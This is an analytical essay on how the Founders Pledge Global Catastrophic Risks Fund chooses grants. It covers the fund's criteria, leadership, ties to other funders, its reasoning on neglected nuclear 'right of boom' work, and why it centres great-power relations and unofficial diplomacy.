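# How the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund Chooses Its Grants

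## What is the fund, and what does it say it looks for?

The Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which opened in 2022, pools donations and grants them to organisations trying to prevent or limit worldwide disasters. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on that scale, such as an event that could kill hundreds of millions of people. The fund focuses mainly on war between great powers, nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered) and advanced artificial intelligence. Much of its money goes to think tanks, research centres and groups that arrange unofficial diplomacy.

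Founders Pledge is a nonprofit for entrepreneurs that began in 2015. It tells job applicants that every member makes a legally binding promise to give a percentage of their personal proceeds to charity when they sell their shares. Members have pledged far more than has been paid out, since a founder may not sell for years. Founders Pledge's *Support our mission* lists more than 2,300 members, over $13.6 billion pledged and $1.9 billion paid out so far. A research team advises members on where to give and manages several pooled funds, including this one. Non-members can also donate to it.

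The fund's main page, Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, lists three aims: to make large catastrophes less likely, to limit the damage if one happens anyway, and to get better at anticipating new risks. The second aim commits the fund to work that assumes prevention has failed, which many donors find uncomfortable.

From the start, Founders Pledge wanted the fund to attract both longtermists and donors who simply don't want millions of people to die. Longtermists think that people in the far future matter morally, often as much as people alive now, so they care a great deal about anything that could end or cripple civilisation. In its 2022 launch announcement, Founders Pledge argued that some work on catastrophic risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if future generations are ignored, and that the two concerns often lead to the same projects. Its example was an international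 agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, which might calm military rivalry now and later serve as a starting point for governing far more powerful AI. Founders Pledge also said that some grants would mainly serve one concern and some the other, so a donor who has only one of these concerns will also be funding grants that mainly serve the other.

The Patient Philanthropy Fund is for donors who would rather wait. It invests gifts, possibly for decades, until its managers see an unusually good moment to spend them. Founders Pledge suggests in *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together* that many people will want to split their giving between the two funds.

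### Values and criteria

Founders Pledge names three values: impact, innovation and flexibility. Under impact, the managers promise a mix of direct work (such as better crisis communications between governments, or protective equipment), research, and "hits-based bets", which are grants that may well fail but would be very valuable if they succeeded. Innovation covers seed money for new projects and new ways of making grants. Flexibility means moving quickly when a crisis breaks out or an opportunity appears.

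The managers then weigh six factors, starting with counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have paid for the same project a month later, the grant only makes the project happen a month sooner. A closely related factor is whether the grant fills a funding gap. In 2022 Founders Pledge had several kinds of gap in mind, including needs too small for traditional philanthropists to notice and projects too expensive for any one donor.

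Two of the factors concern who does the work. Organisational strength means whether a team can carry out its plan. Collaboration with trusted partners covers the experts, officials and other funders who tell the managers about opportunities and help them check their judgement. A fund that relies on people it already trusts will find it harder to discover people it doesn't know.

The fund's criterion of avoiding harm and information hazards is there because a grantmaker in this field can make the world worse in a way that a funder of school meals, for example, mostly can't. An information hazard is true information that does damage by spreading. A careful study of how to make a virus more contagious, for instance, could help someone who wants to do it.

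The last factor is timing. A policy window is a short period when officials are open to proposals they would normally reject or ignore, such as after a near miss or a change of government.

These factors can conflict. Counterfactual impact is often greatest for a new group that nobody else will fund, but such groups also have the least proof of organisational strength. A closing policy window leaves less time to think about harm. Founders Pledge lists the six factors without weights, so an outsider can't tell from the list which of two proposals the fund would choose.

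A few other terms recur in the organisation's reasoning. Neglectedness is how little money and attention a problem or approach gets from others, relative to its importance and tractability. Tractability is how much progress additional money or effort can produce. Leverage means using a grant to shift much larger resources or decisions, typically by influencing a government. Where the managers can't measure effects, they also use "impact multipliers" as a rule of thumb. These are features of the world that make one opportunity more effective than another.

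There are few outside checks on how the managers apply these criteria. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give more and give better, used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge manages it. It has since limited its recommendations to those made by evaluators it has looked into and chosen to rely on, and its *Founders Pledge* entry now offers the fund to donors without a recommendation. The change follows from this rule about evaluators and isn't a judgment of the grants, because Giving What We Can doesn't assess individual charities.

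### How a grant comes about

The fund's managers do much of their work before any proposal exists. Their active grantmaking means spotting a project that should exist but doesn't, finding a team to do it, helping to design it and paying for its first stage. Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) gives an example. Christian Ruhl, then the fund's lead, had published research on "right of boom" work, which tries to limit the damage after a first nuclear weapon goes off. Founders Pledge then worked with Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies to develop a proposal on ending a nuclear war, and the fund paid for it.

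This makes the counterfactual question easier to answer, since a project that the funder helped invent would probably not have happened otherwise. But the people who judge the proposal have also helped write it, so they are less detached than they would be with an ordinary application.

The fund also tends to make grants alongside other donors. The 2022 announcement gave three reasons for this: some projects cost too much for one donor, some recipients prefer to have several, and a varied group of supporters is a public signal about an organisation. In 2025 Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Carnegie set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, which pools money for nuclear work. The consortium received nearly 500 applications to its first open call and made 12 awards totalling $5.44 million.

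On the giving site Every.org, Founders Pledge says the fund's managers generally review grants every quarter and can pay sooner when a promising opportunity is urgent. It also asks charities there not to send unsolicited applications. However, *Our Funds*, which describes all of Founders Pledge's pooled funds, invites requests for funding. The invitation looks like the newer policy, though active grantmaking presumably still shapes many of the choices.

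Founders Pledge covers the cost of running the fund from its own budget, so none of the donated money pays for staff or overheads. This arrangement matters for the question of independence discussed below.

Founders Pledge lists the fund's own grants separately from "advised grants" on the same page. The fund's managers found and evaluated the advised grants, but outside donors paid for them through their own channels. Three advised grants from September 2023 to January 2024 total $5.7 million, the largest being $3 million to launch a new organisation. The fund itself had granted about $3.6 million in total by the end of 2025. Counting the advised grants as the fund's own would overstate what its donors have paid for, but ignoring them would understate its managers' influence.

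### Who has run it

Ruhl joined Founders Pledge in November 2021 from Perry World House, a global affairs think tank at the University of Pennsylvania, according to the Founders Pledge staff profile *Christian Ruhl*. Ruhl wrote the launch announcement and led the fund through its early years. In mid-2025, Founders Pledge's job advertisement *Cause Area Lead* (2025) sought someone to manage the fund alongside Ruhl, set the grantmaking agenda and update the criteria for spending.

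In January 2026 Founders Pledge's *Welcoming Dr. Libbie Prescott* introduced a new lead, a molecular biologist who had worked as a US diplomat and at the US National Academies. She doesn't seem to have stayed in charge for long. By late July Founders Pledge named Matt Lerner, the head of its research team since 2021, as program lead, with Sammy Martin as researcher and Eli Sepulveda as assistant. Founders Pledge's profile *Libbie Prescott* still describes her as overseeing the fund, but the program's team list, which is probably more reliable, doesn't include her.

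The 2025 report lists Ruhl as co-lead for 2025 and part of 2026. So three people have led or co-led this work within a single year, and the job includes rewriting the criteria. Statements from 2022 or 2023 may therefore not reflect the current managers' views.

### From the 2022 plan to the 2026 programme

Even so, most of the original plan remains in place. The fund is now part of a wider Global Catastrophic Risks Program, which also advises donors directly. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* divides the work into four portfolios.

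- Great power conflict and nuclear risk. This includes money for Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries, and for Track 1.5 talks, in which serving officials also take part.
- AI safety and governance, with an emphasis on connecting technical safety research to policy. Founders Pledge also wants advocacy that can survive a change of administration.
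- Biosecurity, where the programme works with other funders to bring in new donors.
- An experimental portfolio for whatever doesn't fit, such as forecasting infrastructure or resilience against several hazards at once.

The 2022 list had five fields, with great-power war and nuclear war as separate entries and "emerging threats" at the end. The fund also promised that year to support forecasting and experimental wargaming. Active grantmaking, seed money and co-funding appear in both years.

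But the emphasis has shifted toward AI. In 2022 AI was third on the list, in an entry that covered both autonomous weapons and transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to remake society. The 2026 programme begins with advanced AI "arriving sooner than expected" and singles out the transition to more powerful systems as the task that most needs international cooperation. It no longer mentions longtermists and non-longtermists, but it still promises to deal with far-future threats while protecting people alive today.

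The fund also now gives higher priority to relations between great powers. In the 2022 announcement, Founders Pledge called international stability a pathway that shapes several of the biggest risks. That is close to a risk factor, something that raises the chance or severity of several catastrophes without being one itself. By 2026 it was calling cooperation between great powers "a precondition" for getting through the arrival of transformative technology, which is a much stronger claim.

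Third, Founders Pledge now describes its place among other funders differently. At the launch, it described the fund as a complement to existing efforts and said it was in touch with longtermist grantmakers about co-funding projects. In 2026, it promises to "move faster than the largest funders can" and to fill gaps where their money is too slow, too politically constrained or too closely associated with specific actors. It calls its independence a strategic asset.

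### How independent is it?

Founders Pledge doesn't name the largest funders in that passage, but Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, must be one of them. Coefficient Giving (2026) said it planned to spend around $1 billion on AI safety and catastrophic biological risk in 2026. It is also the only partner Founders Pledge names in its description of the biosecurity portfolio.

And it has paid a good part of Founders Pledge's bills. Open Philanthropy lists five general support grants to the organisation before 2025:

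| General support grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| First grant | $1,032,947 |
| 2018 | $5,222,653 |
| 2020 | $1,500,000 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| 2023 | $2,250,000 |

It lists another $250,000 for a project called the Multiplier Initiative. Good Ventures' *Founders Pledge — General Support (2025)* (2025) records the latest general support grant, $4 million over two years, awarded in March 2025. Good Ventures paid it on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grant brings general support to about $15 million. Founders Pledge (2025) said it was for operating costs in 2025 and 2026. Spread evenly, that is $2 million a year, about a sixth of the unaudited $11.6 million in operating expenses that Founders Pledge's *Our Impact Model* reports for 2025.

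The operating budget also pays for running the fund, so Coefficient helps cover the managers' time, even though the money they grant comes from other people. Ruhl also joined Coefficient's biosecurity team in June 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Christian Ruhl*. If the 2025 report is right about the dates, he co-led the fund for at least six months while also working for the biggest funder in the field.

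This doesn't show that Coefficient steers the grants. General support goes to the organisation as a whole, and the biosecurity partnership's stated aim is to make that field less dependent on any single funder. Coefficient gave some support to the claim about speed when it described its teams as "acutely capacity-constrained" in the same 2026 notice, an appeal for new staff. A small fund can plausibly support work that overstretched grantmakers haven't got to.

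The claim about association is weaker. Founders Pledge argued in 2022 that a second funder is valuable partly because of what the public infers from a varied list of supporters. A grant from this fund somewhat helps a group show that it doesn't depend on Coefficient, but a suspicious reader could trace the fund's connection to Coefficient in a few minutes.

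## Why does the fund favour neglected work, and how does it look for leverage?

The fund promises to fill gaps, so it needs a way to find them and to tell which are worth filling and which other donors have left alone for good reason. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, Ruhl's 2023 guide for donors, gives the fullest account of how the fund does this.

Ruhl starts from how little anyone knows about nuclear war. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, so nobody can test theories about preventing or limiting nuclear war against many cases. One estimate he cites puts the yearly chance of such a war at around 1%, with a range from 0.1% to 10%. Experts disagree on whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would make the world safer. Donors therefore often don't know whether a project will help or do harm, or by how much.

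### Multiplying instead of measuring

His answer is to look for impact multipliers, which are facts that make some options several times better than others. Donors in global health already do something similar. They start with the world's poorest people, because a given sum does more for them than for people in rich countries. They then notice that malaria is common in many poor places and that bednets are cheap, which leads them to bednet charities. Multiplying such factors gives a ranking of options, but not a figure for lives saved per dollar.

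In Ruhl's nuclear example, a terrorist attack kills 100,000 people and an all-out war kills 1 billion. All else equal, money spent preventing the war is therefore 10,000 times as effective as money spent preventing the attack.

Ruhl acknowledges that all else is not equal. The two risks should be compared by expected deaths, the number of deaths multiplied by the chance that they happen. If the terrorist attack is 100 times as likely as the war, the multiplier drops from 10,000 to 100. Expected deaths are probably still higher for the war. Ruhl cites the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate that the chance of a nuclear war between the US and Russia is 0.38% a year. If only a tenth of such wars became all-out, terrorists would still have to kill 100,000 people about four times a year to match the expected deaths. The multiplier also leaves out how hard each risk is to reduce, and it may be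 much easier to guard nuclear material than to change how two hostile governments behave.

Multiplying also works only when the factors are independent. Ruhl recommends focusing on both the largest wars and the great powers, but the great powers have the largest arsenals, so a donor who counts both as multipliers partly counts the same advantage twice. Founders Pledge doesn't multiply the guide's most striking numbers together (10,000 for the size of the war, 30 for neglect and 50 for leverage), which would give an implausible 15 million. The method seems better at ruling out weak options than at choosing between good ones.

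Ruhl did try an absolute estimate in an appendix. He took private spending on nuclear security in 2021, $32.1 million, and assumed that doubling it would reduce the risk by 1%. He noted that the whole calculation depends on that 1%, which is a subjective guess.

### Is a bigger war disproportionately worse?

Ruhl thinks donors should try to minimise the expected damage from nuclear war, which isn't always the same as pursuing disarmament or preventing any use of a nuclear weapon. He also argues that damage grows faster than the size of the war.

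The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people. A hundred such bombs would kill 7 to 14 million if deaths rose in proportion. But in a 2022 study that Ruhl uses, Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of about that size would kill 27 million people directly. They estimated that more than 250 million could then starve in a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

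Scientists disagree about how bad nuclear winter would be. Estimates of the cooling after this particular war run from almost nothing outside the polar regions to nearly 2°C. The cooling depends heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, and many of the studies with high death tolls assume that farmers don't adapt. Founders Pledge itself calls the science "shoddy". Ruhl replies that even if the starvation estimates were double the true number, more than 100 million people could die. But if the sceptics are right that there would be hardly any cooling, the estimates are too high by much more than a factor of two, and most of the starvation disappears while the 27 million direct deaths remain. That is still two to four times the proportional figure, but a much less dramatic result.

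Vasco Grilo, a quantitative researcher, raised a different objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their money and careers. Using Xia and colleagues' data, he found that the number of people without food rises roughly linearly with the amount of soot. Ruhl doesn't seem to have answered this point in the thread. The same study's largest scenario supports Grilo. A war between the US and Russia with 4,400 warheads, each more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, could kill more than 5 billion people. That is 44 times as many warheads as in the India-Pakistan case but only about 20 times as many deaths. On these figures, harm rises very steeply between one bomb and a hundred, then more slowly than the number of warheads. Ruhl allows for some levelling off, since soot may partly limit its own effect and attackers eventually run out of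 useful targets.

Ruhl also expects super-linear harm because the largest wars might bring down civilisation, perhaps permanently. This possibility can't be checked against crop models, and it matters most to donors who care about the far future. But the case for focusing on large wars doesn't depend on super-linearity, because the 10,000 in Ruhl's example is the ratio of two death tolls.

Another argument for giving priority to preventing the first use of a nuclear weapon is that any use would destroy the taboo against them, so a small war could lead to many more. Ruhl doubts this, pointing out that chemical weapons did not spread into general use after Syria used them against civilians in the 2010s. Other states condemned the attacks, and the US and its allies launched limited strikes in response. He concludes that breaking a norm can weaken or strengthen it, depending on how others respond.

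### The 1-in-30 estimate

If large wars matter most, it's worth knowing who is trying to stop small nuclear wars from becoming large ones. For Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom*, Ruhl counted the money going to "right of boom" work, which deals with the period after a first nuclear strike. He searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index, a database of foundation grants, and picked out the relevant ones by hand from their descriptions. He also checked the records of other funders. To be cautious, he included grants whose purpose was unclear. He found that right of boom work received at most one-thirtieth of nuclear philanthropy.

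James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Ruhl that he would be surprised if the share were that high. Ruhl calls the count a first attempt. The index may miss grants, especially outside the US, and short descriptions are easy to misread. The estimate covers about a decade up to 2022, before the MacArthur Foundation, a major funder, finished leaving the field.

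The grants on Ruhl's list add up to about $16.7 million, including a $500,000 grant to Berkeley that appears twice. About $11 million came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, for research on the climate effects of nuclear war and on producing food afterwards. These two funders therefore paid for most of the listed work on the period after a first strike. But only one grant, $400,000 to George Washington University, was plainly for controlling escalation, which is the work Ruhl most wants donors to support. That grant was roughly a thousandth of nuclear philanthropy over the period, which supports his recommendation better than the 1 in 30 figure does.

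The count of foundation grants leaves out governments. US Strategic Command, which would fight a nuclear war, plans for what happens after deterrence fails, and Ruhl couldn't find out how much it spends on this. Acton thought government interest was a reason for donors to join in, because it's hard to change policy on a subject officials aren't thinking about. That's plausible, but government interest also means the subject is less neglected than the count suggests.

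### Are donors neglecting it for bad reasons?

Low funding is a good sign only if other donors stay away for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. In that case, the best projects may still be unfunded. Ruhl considers eight explanations for the neglect.

Several of these explanations would support his case. Some donors think that nuclear weapons are immoral in themselves and that disarmament should be the only goal. Foundation boards may not want to be linked with Cold War hawks. Acton said that people on the left fear that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help justify new weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove. The work may be too technical for some donors. Researchers may not propose it because they assume nobody will fund it. Donors may also be following the interests of most government departments.

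The other two explanations would be good reasons to avoid the work. One is that it is futile, because a nuclear war would escalate whatever anyone did. Ruhl replies that nobody knows this, and that the world should be ready for accidents in any case. The other is that the work is dangerous, because making a nuclear war look survivable could make leaders more willing to start one. Ruhl agrees that this is a fair concern and says more research could help settle it. He adds that civil defence might deter attackers by making them less sure of what an attack would achieve. Grilo responds that uncertainty is generally one of the causes of war.

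Ruhl's evidence about donors' motives comes mainly from a few expert conversations. These make it plausible that donors neglect the work for bad reasons, but they don't rule out good ones.

### Robust diversification

Because he can't tell which strategy works best, Ruhl recommends robust diversification, an idea he takes from Founders Pledge's climate research. A donor spreads grants across strategies that fail in different circumstances, favouring those that still work in the worst cases. For example, arms control talks need governments willing to cooperate, while research on ending a nuclear war is most useful when cooperation has already failed. Supporting both makes it less likely that all of the donor's grants will fail.

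The worst cases get extra weight because of the claim about harm. If most of the expected deaths come from all-out war, a strategy that works only while deterrence holds leaves much of the danger unaddressed. Other donors already spend heavily on prevention, so a small fund can make the field more balanced by mostly funding work they neglect.

This works only if the strategies fail in different circumstances. Panic or a broken communications link could cause both a first strike and the failure to stop a second, and then both kinds of work would fail at once.

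### Does 30 times less money mean 30 times more good?

Ruhl writes that the impact multiplier could be 30, and thinks the true figure is probably higher. But the figure of 30 follows only if the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, and if the two kinds of work are equally important and equally tractable.

The table shows what happens when some of this changes. These figures are an illustration and not the fund's own calculation.

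| Assumption | Value of an extra dollar right of boom, compared with prevention |
|---|---|
| Returns fall in proportion to spending | 30 times |
| Returns fall more slowly, with the square root of spending | about 5.5 times |
| Returns fall in proportion, but the work is one-tenth as tractable | 3 times |
| Returns fall more slowly and the work is one-tenth as tractable | about 0.55 times |

In the last row the neglected work is the worse choice. Nobody has good evidence about which row is closest to the truth.

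The chance of an all-out nuclear war is the chance of a first strike multiplied by the chance that it escalates that far, so reducing either one by 10% prevents the same number of expected deaths from all-out war. Preventing a first strike also saves the people who would die in a limited war. Ruhl might answer that almost all the damage from a nuclear war would come after the first bomb, but that doesn't make right of boom work more important. The case for it has to come from neglect and tractability.

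A forum commenter called Stephen questioned the work's tractability. He wrote that leaders struggle to control escalation once a war has started, and that outsiders have fewer ways to influence them because decisions become more centralised. Ruhl agreed that this was probably the biggest issue. He still expected some easy gains because so few people had looked, and named possible projects such as keeping a nuclear war with North Korea limited and improving communication with China during a war. But Ruhl was treating neglect as evidence of tractability, and donors may have ignored the field because there is little to find.

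Grilo questioned whether dealing with the consequences of a nuclear first strike is neglected. Governments would spend enormous sums on this after a strike, when it would be too late to spend money on preventing the strike. If there is a 0.1% chance each year of a full-scale nuclear war, and the world would spend $1 trillion in response, the expected spending is $1 billion a year. That is more than 30 times the roughly $30 million a year that Ruhl thought was left for nuclear philanthropy. Grilo accepted that money spent in advance would do more good. But even if it were 30 times as effective, the $1 billion would be worth about $33 million a year of advance spending, so prevention and dealing with the consequences would be about equally funded.

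Ruhl replied that many nuclear wars would move too fast for donors to respond, and that donors might have no money left to give after a financial collapse. New technologies and policy changes also take years. Another commenter, Johannes (presumably Johannes Ackva, who co-wrote the climate research behind robust diversification), thought that advance spending was probably thousands of times as effective, and for some projects infinitely so. No amount of money will set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow once they are at war. If advance spending is 1,000 times as effective, Grilo's $1 billion would be worth only $1 million spent in advance.

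The replies are convincing for hotlines and escalation control. Grilo's objection is stronger for food and recovery, where governments could still do a lot after a catastrophe. Those two subjects account for about a quarter of the money on Ruhl's list.

### Leverage through governments

Even with all the money in nuclear philanthropy, a donor couldn't do much directly, because governments own the weapons, make the decisions, and have far larger budgets than any foundation. Ruhl therefore recommends policy advocacy in a broad sense, including think tank research meant for officials.

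His main example is Cooperative Threat Reduction, a US programme to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. As the Soviet Union collapsed, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation funded Ash Carter, a Harvard professor who later became US defence secretary, to study who would control its nuclear arsenal. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar were already considering a law, and Carter's report and drafting advice probably helped them pass it sooner. The programme later helped eliminate more than 7,500 nuclear warheads.

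Ruhl estimates that the foundations spent $5 million to $10 million, and that the US government spent over $5 billion between 1992 and 2005. He uses the higher figure for the foundations and credits them with 10% of the result. That comes to $500 million in government spending, or 50 times what the foundations spent, and 750 warheads, or about 75 for every $1 million.

The 10% is a guess, and the multiplier is proportional to it. If the senators would have acted almost as quickly without Carter, and the foundations deserve only 1% of the credit, the multiplier is 5. A bigger problem is that Ruhl chose a famous success. Donors pay for many policy reports that change nothing. If one attempt in 50 worked this well and the rest failed, each dollar of philanthropy would move about one dollar of government money on average. The calculation also counts money and warheads, although Ruhl warns elsewhere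 in the guide that disarmament isn't the same as reducing expected damage.

The case does show that a small grant can matter a lot when officials are already looking for a plan. Founders Pledge suggested that donors might copy the approach with a research and policy project on deterrence between the US, Russia and China. Ruhl thought $1 million to $10 million a year could make a real difference.

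### The same reasoning for pandemics and AI

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* focuses on the worst pandemics, just as its nuclear work focuses on the largest wars. A few extreme outbreaks do more harm than many smaller ones combined, and Founders Pledge argues that governments and foundations spend billions on health security but neglect these extremes. It recommends defences that work against any germ, such as better protective equipment, and advocacy to shift public spending. In nuclear philanthropy, the same principles lead to work on what happens after prevention fails, but here they often lead to prevention, because other funders have left different gaps in the two fields.

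The argument about AI relies more on the weakness of governments. In Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, the researcher Tom Barnes, who had worked on AI policy in the UK government, concluded that governments were unprepared and short of resources, and that donors should step in. Founders Pledge recommended work on resilience, government capacity, coordination between the major players and technical safety. But philanthropists may fund a field even when governments neglect it. Coefficient Giving's spending plans alone mean the fund can't treat all of AI safety as neglected and has to look for neglected approaches within it.

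### Will the gaps last?

Founders Pledge estimated in 2026 that philanthropists give $1 million to $4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the US (Track II and Track 1.5 talks). A single $1 million grant could therefore be a quarter or more of a year's funding. Founders Pledge's estimate for catastrophic biosecurity is much larger, from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The biosecurity total for 2026 could be higher still, depending on how much of Coefficient's planned $1 billion goes to the field.

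Fortunes made in AI could soon change these figures. According to *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the think tank the Center for Global Development (CGD), the boom could lead to $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion and noted that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If one dollar in every 10,000 of CGD's lower figure went to backchannel diplomacy, the field would get $5 million a year from that alone, more than its current total funding.

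The money may be slow to arrive. Allardice and Goldberg (2026) warned in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that many new donors will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on. American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of their assets each year, but a substantial part of that goes to other donor-advised funds. David Goldberg is the president of Founders Pledge, which advises this kind of donor, so he has an interest in the argument.

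New donors may also have other priorities. CGD's own suggestions include malaria nets and education. Money from people with large stakes in AI companies could also be awkward for unofficial talks about AI between rival governments, because participants need to trust that the funder isn't promoting a company's interests. Backchannel diplomacy could therefore remain short of suitable money even if total philanthropy grows quickly. Technical AI safety and biosecurity are easier for these donors to support, so the fund's estimates of how neglected those fields are will likely go out of date first.

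## Why does the fund put relations between great powers at the centre?

A shortage of money is a good reason to fund unofficial diplomacy only if relations between great powers strongly affect the risks the fund cares about. Founders Pledge thinks they affect nearly all of those risks, which would make great-power relations a risk factor. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced this term to the field in *The Precipice* (2020), borrowing the idea from public health, where researchers count deaths from cancer and heart disease separately but also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asked how much of this century's existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) would disappear without great-power war, and guessed that it might be as much as a tenth.

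### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a calm decade and a 2% chance in a hostile one. The three risks add up to 3% in a calm decade and 6% in a hostile one. If the two kinds of decade are equally likely, the expected total is 4.5%. Cutting the chance of a hostile decade from 50% to 45% lowers that total by 0.15 percentage points, to 4.35%. If hostility raised only one of the three risks, the reduction would be 0.05 points.

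A donor could also reduce risk by 0.15 percentage points by working on AI alone, but would have to cut the AI risk by a tenth, from 1.5% to 1.35%. So the choice depends on whether it's easier to make hostility a tenth less likely or AI a tenth less dangerous, and the example doesn't show which.

Five percentage points is also far more than a small fund could hope to achieve. If $1 million of talks instead made hostility less likely by a hundredth of a percentage point, the total risk would fall by three in a million. If each catastrophe killed 100 million people, that would save 300 lives on average, which is very good value. If the talks had a hundredth of that effect, they would save three lives on average, and many ordinary charities would do better with the same money. No one could tell which effect the talks had had by watching what happened afterwards.

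### From "pathway" to "precondition"

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, which predates the fund, used Ord's term and said that conflict "plausibly increases" the chance of other disasters. The "pathway" claim at the 2022 launch was about as modest, since it is true if international stability affects several big risks even slightly.

Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* calls technological competition between great powers a "root driver" of catastrophic risk, and probably one of the biggest. This rivalry produces arms races, paranoia and secretive bureaucracies, each of which may add to the danger.

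Taken literally, the "precondition" of 2026 means that even excellent technical work won't be enough without cooperation between great powers. That's hard to defend, because one country might get far enough ahead to take its time over safety, or safety methods might become so cheap that rivals adopt them out of self-interest.

Deterrence is another possibility. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that AI could raise the odds of great-power conflict, but they propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals would sabotage it. This requires much less than cooperation, but it still requires some communication, because a state that mistakes sabotage for the start of a war may respond by going to war. "Root driver" describes the fund's reasoning better, and it's enough to justify funding diplomacy.

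### How rivalry could lead to catastrophe

In the earlier report, Founders Pledge put the chance of a war on the scale of the Second World War or larger at about one in three over the next hundred years, or roughly 4% a decade if the risk is constant. The estimate combines three models, weighted by judgement. One uses the historical rate of about two major wars a century, which on its own would imply about an 86% chance of at least one more in the next hundred years if wars occur at random. The final figure therefore depends heavily on the weight given to the models that predict a lower risk.

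Founders Pledge then traced five routes from great-power tension to an existential catastrophe: failure to cooperate on other threats, technological disaster, nuclear war, permanent totalitarian rule, and a war that leaves humanity too weak to survive the next disaster. It attributed most of the risk to failed cooperation and new technologies such as AI, both of which could lead to catastrophe without a war. So the fund has reason to care about hostility itself, as well as the large wars that its nuclear work focuses on.

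The later report covers seven effects of technological competition, which fall into three groups. Competition can raise the risk of war, raise the risk of accidents, and cause dangerous technologies to spread.

The nuclear case shows how tension can turn confusion into war. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* retells an episode from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when officers on a Soviet submarine argued about launching a nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, happened to be on board and was the only one to oppose the launch. Without the tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, the officers would have had no reason to consider launching it.

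For AI, the worry is that a state will deploy a system before learning how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a formal model of this choice. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. But it may use the technology while still behind if it is capable and hostility is high. The model suggests that donors might achieve a lot by modestly improving relations, but only if hostility falls below the level at which the lagging state would take that risk.

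Biological weapons provide the clearest historical case. After President Nixon renounced them and the US signed the treaty banning them, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a defector from the Soviet programme, wrote that they believed the continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick was cover for an offensive programme. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, and pathogens escaped from its laboratories. Soviet officials may have wanted the programme anyway and found the suspicion convenient. Weapons can also spread through theft, as cyberweapons built by the US did.

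### The fund's own doubts

Founders Pledge says the size of these effects is very uncertain, and that it is unclear whether some of them raise or lower risk. More intense competition could reduce risk if it pushed states to develop better defences. A divided world may also be less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. If biological risk in the worked example were 2% in a calm decade and 1% in a hostile one, the gain from making hostility less likely would fall from 0.15 points to 0.05.

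Specialists disagree about how faster AI development would affect international security. In RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection produced with Perry World House, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could help stability, while Miles Brundage argues that racing risks disaster. This debate concerns an assumption made by Founders Pledge, which is among the donors to the RAND initiative behind the collection.

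Founders Pledge's biggest concern is tractability. States have strong reasons to compete, and people inside them have reasons to encourage competition. In an overview of AI governance, Dafoe (2022) called security competition between great powers one of the hardest dynamics to govern. Founders Pledge argues that progress on specific problems is possible even if geopolitics as a whole is intractable. It suggests, for instance, research on how to improve the safety culture of government bureaucracies, and work to make governments' assessments of foreign threats more accurate.

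### Why dialogues?

Unofficial talks fit this narrower aim because some hostility comes from mistakes about a rival's intentions. In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state arms itself because it feels insecure, its rival sees this as preparation for an attack and arms too, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Better information can interrupt this process, but it can't do much about a real conflict of interest, such as the one over Taiwan. The value of the talks therefore depends a lot on how much of the rivalry comes from misunderstanding.

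Ruhl set out the case in Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. He complains that supporters of such talks often speak of "building trust" without explaining how it would change what a government does, and he describes seven overlapping ways the talks might work.

The first is the exchange of information. Participants usually report back to their governments, and everyone knows it. They can learn even from people who are lying. If a Chinese delegation includes an eminent AI safety scientist, American participants can notice whether the others defer to her or ignore her. Analysts can then compare impressions from several dialogues with other evidence, such as satellite images or purchases of computer hardware. Honest exchange may also show that the other side really is hostile. Ruhl considers this useful knowledge, though it could make the rivalry worse.

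Dialogues can also solve technical problems that diplomats lack the time or expertise to solve. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy". During deadlocked talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet side objected to inspectors on its territory, and scientists at an unofficial meeting proposed sealed seismic detectors that could tell a test from an earthquake. The idea helped get the talks moving, although the eventual treaty didn't use the detectors.

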